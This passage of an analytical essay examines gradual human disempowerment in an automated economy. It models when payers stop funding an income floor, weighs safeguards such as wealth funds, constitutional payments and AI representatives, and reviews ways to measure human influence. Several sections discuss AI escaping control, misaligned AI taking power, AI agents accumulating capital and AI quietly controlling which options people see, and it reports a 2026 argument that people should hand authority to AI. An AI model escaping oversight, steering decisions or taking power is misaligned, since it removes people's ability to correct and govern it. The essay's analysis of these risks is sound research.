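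Finally, leaders must be unable or unwilling to reverse the process. The strongest evidence against this would be a government that took an important task back from AI after a warning, accepted the disadvantages, and was not overtaken by its rivals. Smaller tests are possible much sooner. A ministry could switch off its drafting system for one month a year and have its officials write the rules. If their rules were nearly as good, the minister would know that she could still refuse an AI draft and have her officials write an alternative.

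## How long could such an arrangement last?

Managed dependency could end without anyone trying to reverse it. It combines a payment, human control of the AI systems and a loss of freedom, and these may last for different lengths of time.

Payments can outlast the governments that introduce them. Germany's public pension scheme began with a law passed by Bismarck's government in 1889, and the scheme has survived the fall of the monarchy, the Weimar Republic and the Nazi dictatorship. A loss of freedom can also outlast a payment. If a government stopped paying people who had no means of making it start again, their disempowerment would go from relative to absolute. Human control might also end before the payments do. If the minister lost control of the AI systems that run Marta's income floor, they might go on paying her every month, and she would have no reason to notice.

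### When would a payer stop paying?

A simple model shows what the payment depends on. The payer could be a government, a group of owners or an AI system, and it keeps paying as long as:

cost of the floor per person ≤ economic value + threat + commitment

Economic value is what the payer would lose if the person became too poor or ill to work. Threat is the chance of revolt or electoral defeat if the payer stops paying, multiplied by the damage the payer would suffer. Commitment is what the payer would give out of conviction, habit or respect for the law, even if it gained nothing.

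The numbers in the table are illustrations, not forecasts, and are given as percentages of output per person at the time. Economic value is the revenue from a 40 per cent tax on wages, which fall from 60 per cent of output to 30, 5 and then 0. In a revolt or lost election, the payer would lose half of all output, and the chance of either happening falls from 40 per cent to 20, 4, 1 and 0. The floor keeps the same purchasing power throughout. In the four later rows, output per person is 2, 3, 8 and 40 times today's level with slower growth, and 2.5, 5, 20 and 200 times with faster growth.

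| Work that machines can do | Economic value | Threat | Commitment | Most the payer will pay | Cost of floor, slower growth | Cost of floor, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's share | 24 | 20 | 1 | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| About half | 12 | 10 | 1 | 23 | 10 | 8 |
| Nearly all | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6.7 | 4 |
| All | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| All, decades later | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

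With slower growth, the payer stops paying for the income floor when machines can do nearly all the work. Decades later, the floor would cost only half of what the payer would willingly give, but by then people might have gone without it for a generation. If growth is faster, the payer never has a reason to stop. The most dangerous period is therefore the middle of automation, when people have lost most of their bargaining power but supporting them still takes a noticeable share of output.

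A commitment of 3 instead of 1 would keep the payments going in every row. For comparison, rich countries together spend roughly 0.3 per cent of their income on foreign aid, which goes to people who can't vote in their elections. Governments would presumably do more for their own citizens.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* recommends tying a basic income to total output or total capital, because a fixed, equal payment does not narrow the gaps between people's incomes. In the model, tying the payment to output would keep its cost at 20 in every row, and the payer would stop paying once machines could do nearly all the work, however fast the economy grew. People would get a fair share of growth, but they would have to rely on a commitment to pay 20 forever.

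Whoever funds people's incomes will not necessarily keep paying just because the cost is small. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers an AI far more capable than people that wants to use all the Sun's light. To leave Earth its share, the AI would have to give up less than a billionth of that light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 out of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. The comparison is a fair warning about a payer with no commitment to supporting people. But many rich people give a far larger share of their wealth to causes they care about, so even a small commitment could be enough.

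It is hard to tell how much of today's redistribution comes from commitment and how much from fear of revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) argues that elites redistribute exactly as much as they must to prevent a revolution. In 2019, the United States and Finland had almost the same inequality before taxes and benefits, with Gini coefficients of 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, the American figure was 0.395 and the Finnish one 0.273. Finland does not seem closer to revolution than the United States, so elections and commitment probably explain more of the difference than fear of revolt does.

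The model also treats the population as one person, whereas a real government could pay only the groups that could still cause it trouble.

### Revolt

People are most likely to revolt soon after a sudden loss. In Ova's model, they compare their lives with what they are used to, and they join a revolt only while their lives are enough worse. Research on happiness suggests that people get used to half of a change within 1.4 to 3.1 years, so revolution remains possible for about four to nine years. Ova points out that the revolutions of 1789, 1917, 1979 and 1989 came within about five years of the shocks behind them. Four well-known successes are weak evidence for the exact length of this period, but the mechanism is plausible.

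Because people get used to having less, a government has a strong reason to cut the guaranteed income slowly. Suppose the original income is 100 points, people revolt only when they are at least 10 points below what they are used to, and they get used to half of any change in two years. After an overnight cut of 30 points, a revolt would be possible for about three years. A cut of 3 points a year for ten years would take away just as much, but people would never be more than about 9 points below what they were used to, so a revolt would never become possible.

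Introducing an income floor could have a similar effect. On the same assumptions, someone whose income fell by 60 points when she lost her job would be ready to revolt for about five years, and a floor that replaced half the loss would shorten that period by two years.

Angry people also need to know that others are angry before they act against a government. Ova argues that a city square or a single television channel shows everyone the same thing, while personalised feeds let "a million people" hold "the same grievance separately". In his model, people who get only private information attack a government only in extreme conditions. But a cut to a universal payment would be public information. A government could avoid this by paying each person a slightly different amount and changing the amounts at different times.

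### Rival owners and rival states

The people in control may fall out with one another, and the losing side may look for popular support. In 1867, Disraeli's Conservatives roughly doubled the British electorate, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. A faction in an automated country would have reason to do the same if whoever won elections controlled the machines, but the public would have little to offer either side if control belonged to whoever held the passwords.

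Competition between countries threatens the floor more directly. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give more power to AI. An expensive floor could also make a country fall behind. In a fully automated economy whose machines are worth four times its annual output, reinvesting another 20 per cent of output would add about 5 points to yearly growth. If a country with no floor grew by 15 per cent a year, and one that paid out a fifth of its output grew by 10 per cent, the first economy would be about twice as large as the second after 15 years. If the floor cost only 1 per cent of output, the country paying it would be about 3 per cent behind. Military competition therefore gives governments a reason to let the floor shrink as a share of output, even if they do not want to abolish it.

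### Land and energy

A guaranteed income can keep its official value while its recipients become poorer. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could make entertainment abundant while AI systems bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials. Suppose Marta spends half her money on rent, food and heating, whose prices triple, and half on things whose prices fall by 90 per cent. Her cost of living rises by 55 per cent. If the average household, which owns more machines than she does, spends only a fifth of its budget on those necessities, its cost of living falls by about a third. A government that adjusted the guaranteed income to average prices could legally cut her payment by about a third, although her own costs had risen by more than half.

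Kulveit and colleagues add that past systems needed people to run, so those that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed. An automated economy could keep running while its human population shrank.

### AI that can do every job

Some critics think the arrangement could never become stable. If AI can do every job, it can also design pathogens in weapons laboratories and build its own successors at AI companies. They argue that people could live quietly on payments for decades only if progress stopped just after machines learned the last human job and just before the machines became dangerous. The handful of governments or companies in charge would also have to remain roughly equal in power.

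People would have to keep control of every new generation of AI, which is a strong argument against a permanent order. If a new generation arrived each year and each had a 2 per cent chance of escaping control permanently, the chance that at least one had escaped would reach about half after 34 years.

The argument is weaker against an arrangement that lasts 10 or 20 years. Managed dependency does not require AI progress to stop, since people would not get their jobs back as AI improved. Most people could also become dependent before AI could do everything, while electricians and a few others kept their bargaining power.

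Fear of dangerous AI could prolong the arrangement. Governments worried about engineered pandemics might allow only a few closely guarded organisations to run the most capable systems. That might well be a sensible precaution, but everyone else would depend on those organisations and could not build an alternative.

### Upheaval before the machines arrive

In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička faults gradual accounts for leaving out popular resistance and expects trouble much earlier. He proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development, which can happen before that AI exists. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to ruin them could stop it through votes, strikes or sabotage, which would make the prediction that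 alarmed them false.

Jedlička thinks displaced professionals may organise better than the weavers who smashed looms. He cites research showing that people try to restore a freedom they feel someone is taking away. Other people may defend the systems because they have become attached to an AI companion.

Upheaval would not necessarily free anyone. Jedlička accepts that a government could suppress it and delay change for decades, or that a revolution could provoke a counter-revolution. He also accepts that people might lose influence gradually for a long time before a sudden revolt. The theory is hard to test because almost any course of events would fit it, but it corrects the assumption that people will not object until they are powerless. In the payment model, early resistance would come in the first two rows of the table, where a government still has a lot to lose.

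### Little influence, or no way back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes people's influence now from their chance of losing it permanently, and a society can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In a dictatorship where people have almost no say but soldiers, engineers and miners are still human, the population's influence might be 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding permanent loss. In a prosperous democracy that is retiring the last people who can run its power grid without AI, influence might be 0.6, with only a 40 per cent chance of avoiding permanent loss. A survey of present conditions would rank the democracy far ahead because it would miss this risk.

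Neither figure would show that the loss had become permanent, nor would a failure to recover by a particular date. Anyone who calls a loss irreversible has to explain why there is no realistic way to reverse it. By 1980, Poles had lived under communist rule for more than three decades, and nine years later they voted it out. But Polish workers could also shut down the shipyards and mines by striking, and they would not have had that power if their jobs had been automated.

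Sahoo suggests how dependence on AI could become irreversible. Once a government has lost its experts, training new ones means spending money on people who would do the work more slowly than the AI it already has. In his simulations, combining procedures for contesting AI decisions with rules that direct attention to important problems delays the point of no return to between 25 and 35 years, though this estimate is no more reliable than his earlier one. The cost of training is an obstacle, but a country that had become several times richer could afford it if its leaders wanted to.

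Those in control might prefer to make it harder for people to recover their autonomy. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to hold power forever. If the periods kept doubling and the government had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, it would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving the first five, a total of 310 years. A government that had to secure itself again every ten years, with the same odds each time, would have only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting that long.

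Past rulers have rarely doubled their security in this way, partly because they died and their heirs had other plans. AI could weaken that limit by enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence among several fairly likely developments whose effects could last extremely long. MacAskill notes that small steps can also add up to make such entrenchment less likely, since even a short pause in AI development could give people time to decide whether they need a longer one.

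### A resting point or a stage?

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to hand more and more power to AI even if it does what its users and developers want, and he thinks humanity is unlikely to survive the result for long. One of his readers hopes that people could end up like housecats, cared for by much more powerful creatures whose activities they do not understand, but fears that they will go extinct like the dodo. Housecats have no economic value to most owners and pose no threat, so in the payment model their care depends entirely on their owners' commitment.

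In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud describes a version of this arrangement in which a small remnant of "legacy humans" nominally owns a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. He says keeping them alive would be very cheap, but he isn't sure anyone would keep respecting their property.

Managed dependency as a whole seems more likely to be temporary than permanent. It could last for decades, but only if people kept control of increasingly capable AI and the owners and governments in charge avoided both a destructive war and a successful revolt. The guaranteed income may outlast human control of AI if economic growth makes it cheap to provide soon enough.

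The arrangement seems most likely to end through a change in who holds power. One reader of Kulveit and colleagues expects power to pass to a few people or to misaligned AI. If that happened, the new rulers could leave the payments unchanged, and recipients might notice very little at first. Absolute disempowerment is most likely if people lose their leverage before growth has made them cheap to support, or if rising land and energy prices make them expensive to support again.

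People have the best chance of restoring self-government early on, while others still need some of their work and elected officials control the machines. Later, they would probably depend on someone powerful choosing to give up control. King Juan Carlos of Spain did so after inheriting Franco's powers in 1975, but he also faced a huge wave of strikes.

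## What could keep people free in an automated economy?

Once employers and governments no longer need people, the rights people won earlier may have to protect them for a long time. Safeguards are therefore more useful if they are hard to remove, and some safeguards can only be won early. The table compares the main proposals.

| Safeguard | Freedom it mainly protects | Who could remove it | When it has to start |
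|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Real freedom | The legislature | While voters can still make owners contribute |
| Individual shares | Real freedom, non-domination | The holder, by selling, or the state, by seizing them | Before the fastest growth |
| Payment in the constitution | Non-domination | A large majority, or a government that ignores its courts | While people still have leverage |
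| Access to AI and tools | Real freedom, personal autonomy | Whoever runs the AI | Possibly later, if suppliers still compete |
| AI representatives | Non-domination | The supplier, or a government that restricts them | While officials still have to answer appeals |
| Decisions reserved for people | Collective self-government | Officials who stop checking what they sign | While people still have the skills |

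### Shares instead of payments

A government can end Marta's guaranteed income by leaving it out of the budget. It would have to take her shares to end the income she gets from them, and courts in most countries make that much harder.

In a public wealth fund, the state owns the shares on everyone's behalf. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* lists such a fund among OpenAI's proposals. People can't lose their part of it through a foolish decision, but a government in trouble can spend the money. Norway has kept its fund intact, but from 2009 the Irish government put about 20 billion euros from its national pension reserve into failing banks.

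Individual holdings are safer from politicians, but people may sell them. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed the cash, and managers and a few investors ended up controlling the companies.

When the United States settled the land claims of Alaska Native people in 1971, it gave them shares in new regional and village companies, with the right to elect the directors, but forbade them to sell the shares. Children born later got shares only if they inherited them or existing shareholders voted to include them. An automated economy would have the same problem within a generation, because young people would have no wages to buy shares with.

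Holdings that start equal may also become unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns from 1980 to 2010, which he attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. AI could remove that advantage by giving everyone an equally good adviser. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the argument that everyone's capital would then grow at the same rate, making today's inequalities permanent. In either case, someone who started with nothing would still have nothing, because she could no longer get rich by working or founding a business.

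### Is owning capital enough?

Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people would lose control of a fast-growing AI economy even if they owned all the machines at the start. Like Duvenaud, he compares them to the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance over 100 to 200 years of industrialisation.

A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly everything the tenant didn't need to live on. He had little idea what a cotton mill would earn, so the mill owner, who knew more, paid an ordinary market rent and kept the rest. Millidge expects AI agents to keep some of the value they create in the same way, because human investors won't understand the new businesses well enough to claim all of it. The agents could then invest what they kept. Index funds would not let people capture that value, since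 they hold established companies while most of the growth in a technological revolution goes to new ones.

Even small losses add up. Suppose the economy doubles ten times, making it about a thousand times larger. The original owners end up with 95 per cent of all capital if they receive 99 per cent of the growth on their capital, but only 60 per cent if they receive 90 per cent. Millidge thinks owners have historically captured less than half of the growth. At half, they would end up with 6 per cent of all capital but be 58 times as rich as when they started, which is why Millidge expects people to live very well while losing their influence.

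Kulveit cited this argument in his reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson answered that superhuman AI could invest for owners as venture capitalists do for their clients, so owners would not have to rely on index funds. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to what the systems cost to run, and governments could tax any surplus. Davidson also sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI own property, since a person can let an AI make money for her without supervising it.

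A reader who disagreed noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. Another reader pointed out that the same rules would bar most AI systems from investing, so the few people allowed to invest would benefit most.

Whether humanity as a whole loses out therefore depends largely on whether AI can own things. If it can, the growth that human owners miss may go to machines, as Millidge fears. Otherwise it goes to the founders and investors closest to the new companies, and power becomes concentrated in a small group of people, as Davidson expects. Marta would be in a weak position either way.

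Millidge and Davidson recommend similar rules. Davidson wants a human to be the ultimate owner of any AI-run company unless there is strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. Millidge wants to prevent populations of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own costs. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud doubts that people could keep the most productive beings in the economy out of power forever.

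Shares also give their owners little control over companies. Millidge points out that a company's managers know far more about it than its investors do, and that someone with small stakes in many companies has no reason to study any one of them. Investors can usually stop only the worst abuses. Shares would therefore do more for Marta's real freedom than for her part in collective self-government.

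Kulveit's other objection is that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson asked why this would matter more after automation, since property already depends on the state. He was told that people who lose their savings today can still work. In 2010, the Hungarian government told about three million people to hand their private pension savings to the state or lose future state pension rights. Nearly all complied, but most still had wages. If Marta lost 50,000 euros, she could replace it in about 14 years by saving 300 euros a month from her warehouse pay. Duvenaud thinks it is hard to see how anyone with no labour to sell would recover from such a loss.

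To make individual stakes last, Davidson suggests that the state tax AI, give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. The state would then not have to redistribute income every year. To pay Marta 2,000 euros a month from a 4 per cent return, she would need 600,000 euros, which no government could give everyone today. If she received 20,000 euros and reinvested everything, she would reach that sum in about 36 years at a 10 per cent return, or 13 years at 30 per cent. A country that wanted to act while people still had leverage would have to hand out stakes too small to live on, and support people in some other way until the stakes had grown.

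### Writing the payment into a constitution

Courts have used constitutions to protect payments from government cuts. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2010 that everyone has a right to the minimum needed for a dignified life. In 2019, it struck down rules that let job centres cut a claimant's benefit by more than 30 per cent for refusing work. Illinois's constitution forbids the state to reduce public employees' pensions. In 2015, the state's supreme court unanimously overturned a law that did so, although the pension funds were roughly $100 billion short.

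A constitution can't enforce itself. James Madison asked whether it was enough to trust "parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*), and he thought it was not. He wanted each branch of government to have both the means and a motive to resist the others. The judges in Germany and Illinois could rely on officials to carry out their rulings. If software made the payments and the cabinet controlled the software, a judge's order might change nothing. A country could reduce this risk by letting the courts control the payment system, but someone would then need to oversee the courts.

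Entrenchment also limits self-government. If changing the payment takes a two-thirds majority, a third of the legislature can block an increase as well as a cut. A constitution could instead fix the payment as a share of national income. This would avoid regular fights over the amount, but the chosen share might prove badly wrong.

People would have to win this protection early, because introducing it requires the same large majority. Irwin and colleagues similarly argue for passing AI taxes before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. They wrongly claim that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty, but their point about timing doesn't depend on that claim.

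### Access to AI and productive tools

With capable AI of their own, people could start businesses, check what officials tell them and make some of what they need. In its proposals in Noema, OpenAI accepts that governments may have to restrict the most powerful systems for safety, but argues that taking part in the economy should instead depend on access to AI that is useful, affordable and private.

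Second-best AI may be worth little in a competitive market. Marta could use hers to design furniture, but a company with a better model and its own robots would sell a similar table for less. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* stresses that capital includes factories and data centres as well as money. Without machines, Marta couldn't make what she designed. A right to time on shared robots would help her more than a model alone, though even a mediocre model could help her contest a bill or repair her heating.

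In 2010, Finland made a one-megabit-per-second broadband connection a legal right, and it later had to raise the minimum speed as people's needs grew. A right to AI would go out of date faster unless the law tied it to the systems that businesses and officials use. In 2025, Estonia began giving about 20,000 secondary school pupils access to AI through agreements with technology companies. A supplier can end such a service or change how it behaves, but a model on a person's own computer would be much harder to take away.

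### AI that acts for one person

Davidson suggests that many problems of overseeing an automated state would disappear if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. That AI could have answered a Robodebt letter within minutes, tracked down the old payslips and filed an appeal. 400,000 competent appeals might have brought down the scheme in its first year.

An early attempt at automated legal help had mixed results. DoNotPay began in 2015 by helping motorists contest parking fines, and later advertised a "robot lawyer". In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of never testing whether the service was as good as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Today's AI is far more capable, but a user still can't easily tell whether an AI representing her is competent or loyal.

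A bigger weakness is that AI representatives can't make anyone act on their arguments. If the ministry's own AI rejected all 400,000 appeals overnight, the recipients would be no better off. A lawyer is useful because a court can overrule the ministry, so AI representatives would supplement courts and elections, not replace them. They could give people new leverage by helping them organise, for example by arranging a rent strike among a million tenants in an afternoon. A government would be most likely to forbid this use, as Duvenaud warned.

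### Decisions that only people may take

Another approach is to reserve some decisions for people, even if AI could make them faster or better. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends considering minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* adds that people must be able to contest a decision and identify who is responsible for it, and that schools must teach Americans to use AI without giving up their own judgment.

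Since 2018, European Union law has given people a qualified right not to be subject to seriously harmful decisions made by machines alone. Organizations could get around this by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends. In 2023, the EU's highest court partly closed that loophole by ruling that a German credit score counted as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. Rival powers have also reached a limited agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither government can inspect the other's systems to verify this.

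Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be only a stopgap, because the more a rule costs, the more people gain by evading it. Davidson objects to the goal of keeping people in charge, which he compares to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He doubts that handing decisions to well-aligned AI is a loss.

### The argument among AI companies in November 2026

AI executives publicly argued about this after a report on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, wrote for Axios that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources said some employees agreed that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. These employees reason that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing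 its decisions would be irrational or even unethical, like continuing to drive after self-driving cars had proved safer.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

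Rival executives took the opposing view without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that not all of them welcomed it.

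Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said companies might need to slow or stop some automation, for instance when AI helps build its successors without enough human supervision. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talked about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

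The executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should stay in charge of society, and their companies all sell AI that takes over more of society's work. The distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable for a single task, but it becomes less clear as AI takes on more of them. The minister who could no longer check her department's rules had never agreed to let AI govern. She had only bought a drafting service and later replaced it with a faster one. A promise to keep people in charge would be more informative if it specified which tasks people must be able to take back and how to check that they still can.

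### Measuring human influence

Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics that might give some warning, including AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision.

The number of decisions AI makes depends heavily on what counts as a decision. If a bank's AI approves a million small loans under a policy that the directors wrote and understand, AI makes nearly all of the bank's decisions, but the directors are still in control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many such measures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. Programmers who let AI write all their code might be doing what they want.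 The post suggests interviewing people about how they use AI and checking whether they can predict what a system will do.

Moon and Boudreaux instead look at which groups have the power to decide. They call a group "decisive" if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, and they study the smallest such groups. In a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten smallest decisive groups, all entirely human. If AI systems replace two members, only one of the ten is entirely human, but every group still needs at least one person. If AI replaces a third member, no group is entirely human, and the three AI systems can outvote the two remaining people. Counting only the seats held by AI would make the third replacement look no more important than the first two.

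Moon and Boudreaux use the term "agenda control" for AI choosing the options that people see. Counting votes would not detect it, because a committee's five members could all be human and still be picking from three proposals that an AI had selected from twenty. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says this would be practically invisible, because people would not know about the options that AI had left out. A committee could test for it by occasionally having a separate team draw up options without AI.

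Boudreaux also wants to track how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task one system handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to examine how a new model might affect human decision-making before organisations adopt it. A fall in overrides would be as ambiguous as a fall in officials' objections. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also suggests planting errors to see whether overseers catch them. One reader replied that this would miss failures caused by the institution the overseers work in. An official might spot the error and keep quiet for fear of being held liable, or report it to a department that takes a year to respond.

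Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether a loss of influence is reversible by checking whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the experts and institutional knowledge this would require. A hospital could pass such a test and still be unable to afford the change if its competitors stayed automated.

Most of these measures treat people as one group, so a country where one man made every important decision himself would get a perfect score for human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a single score for human influence doesn't show how that influence is distributed. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes to track the balance of power among the groups that build, use and are affected by AI, which would fill part of the gap.
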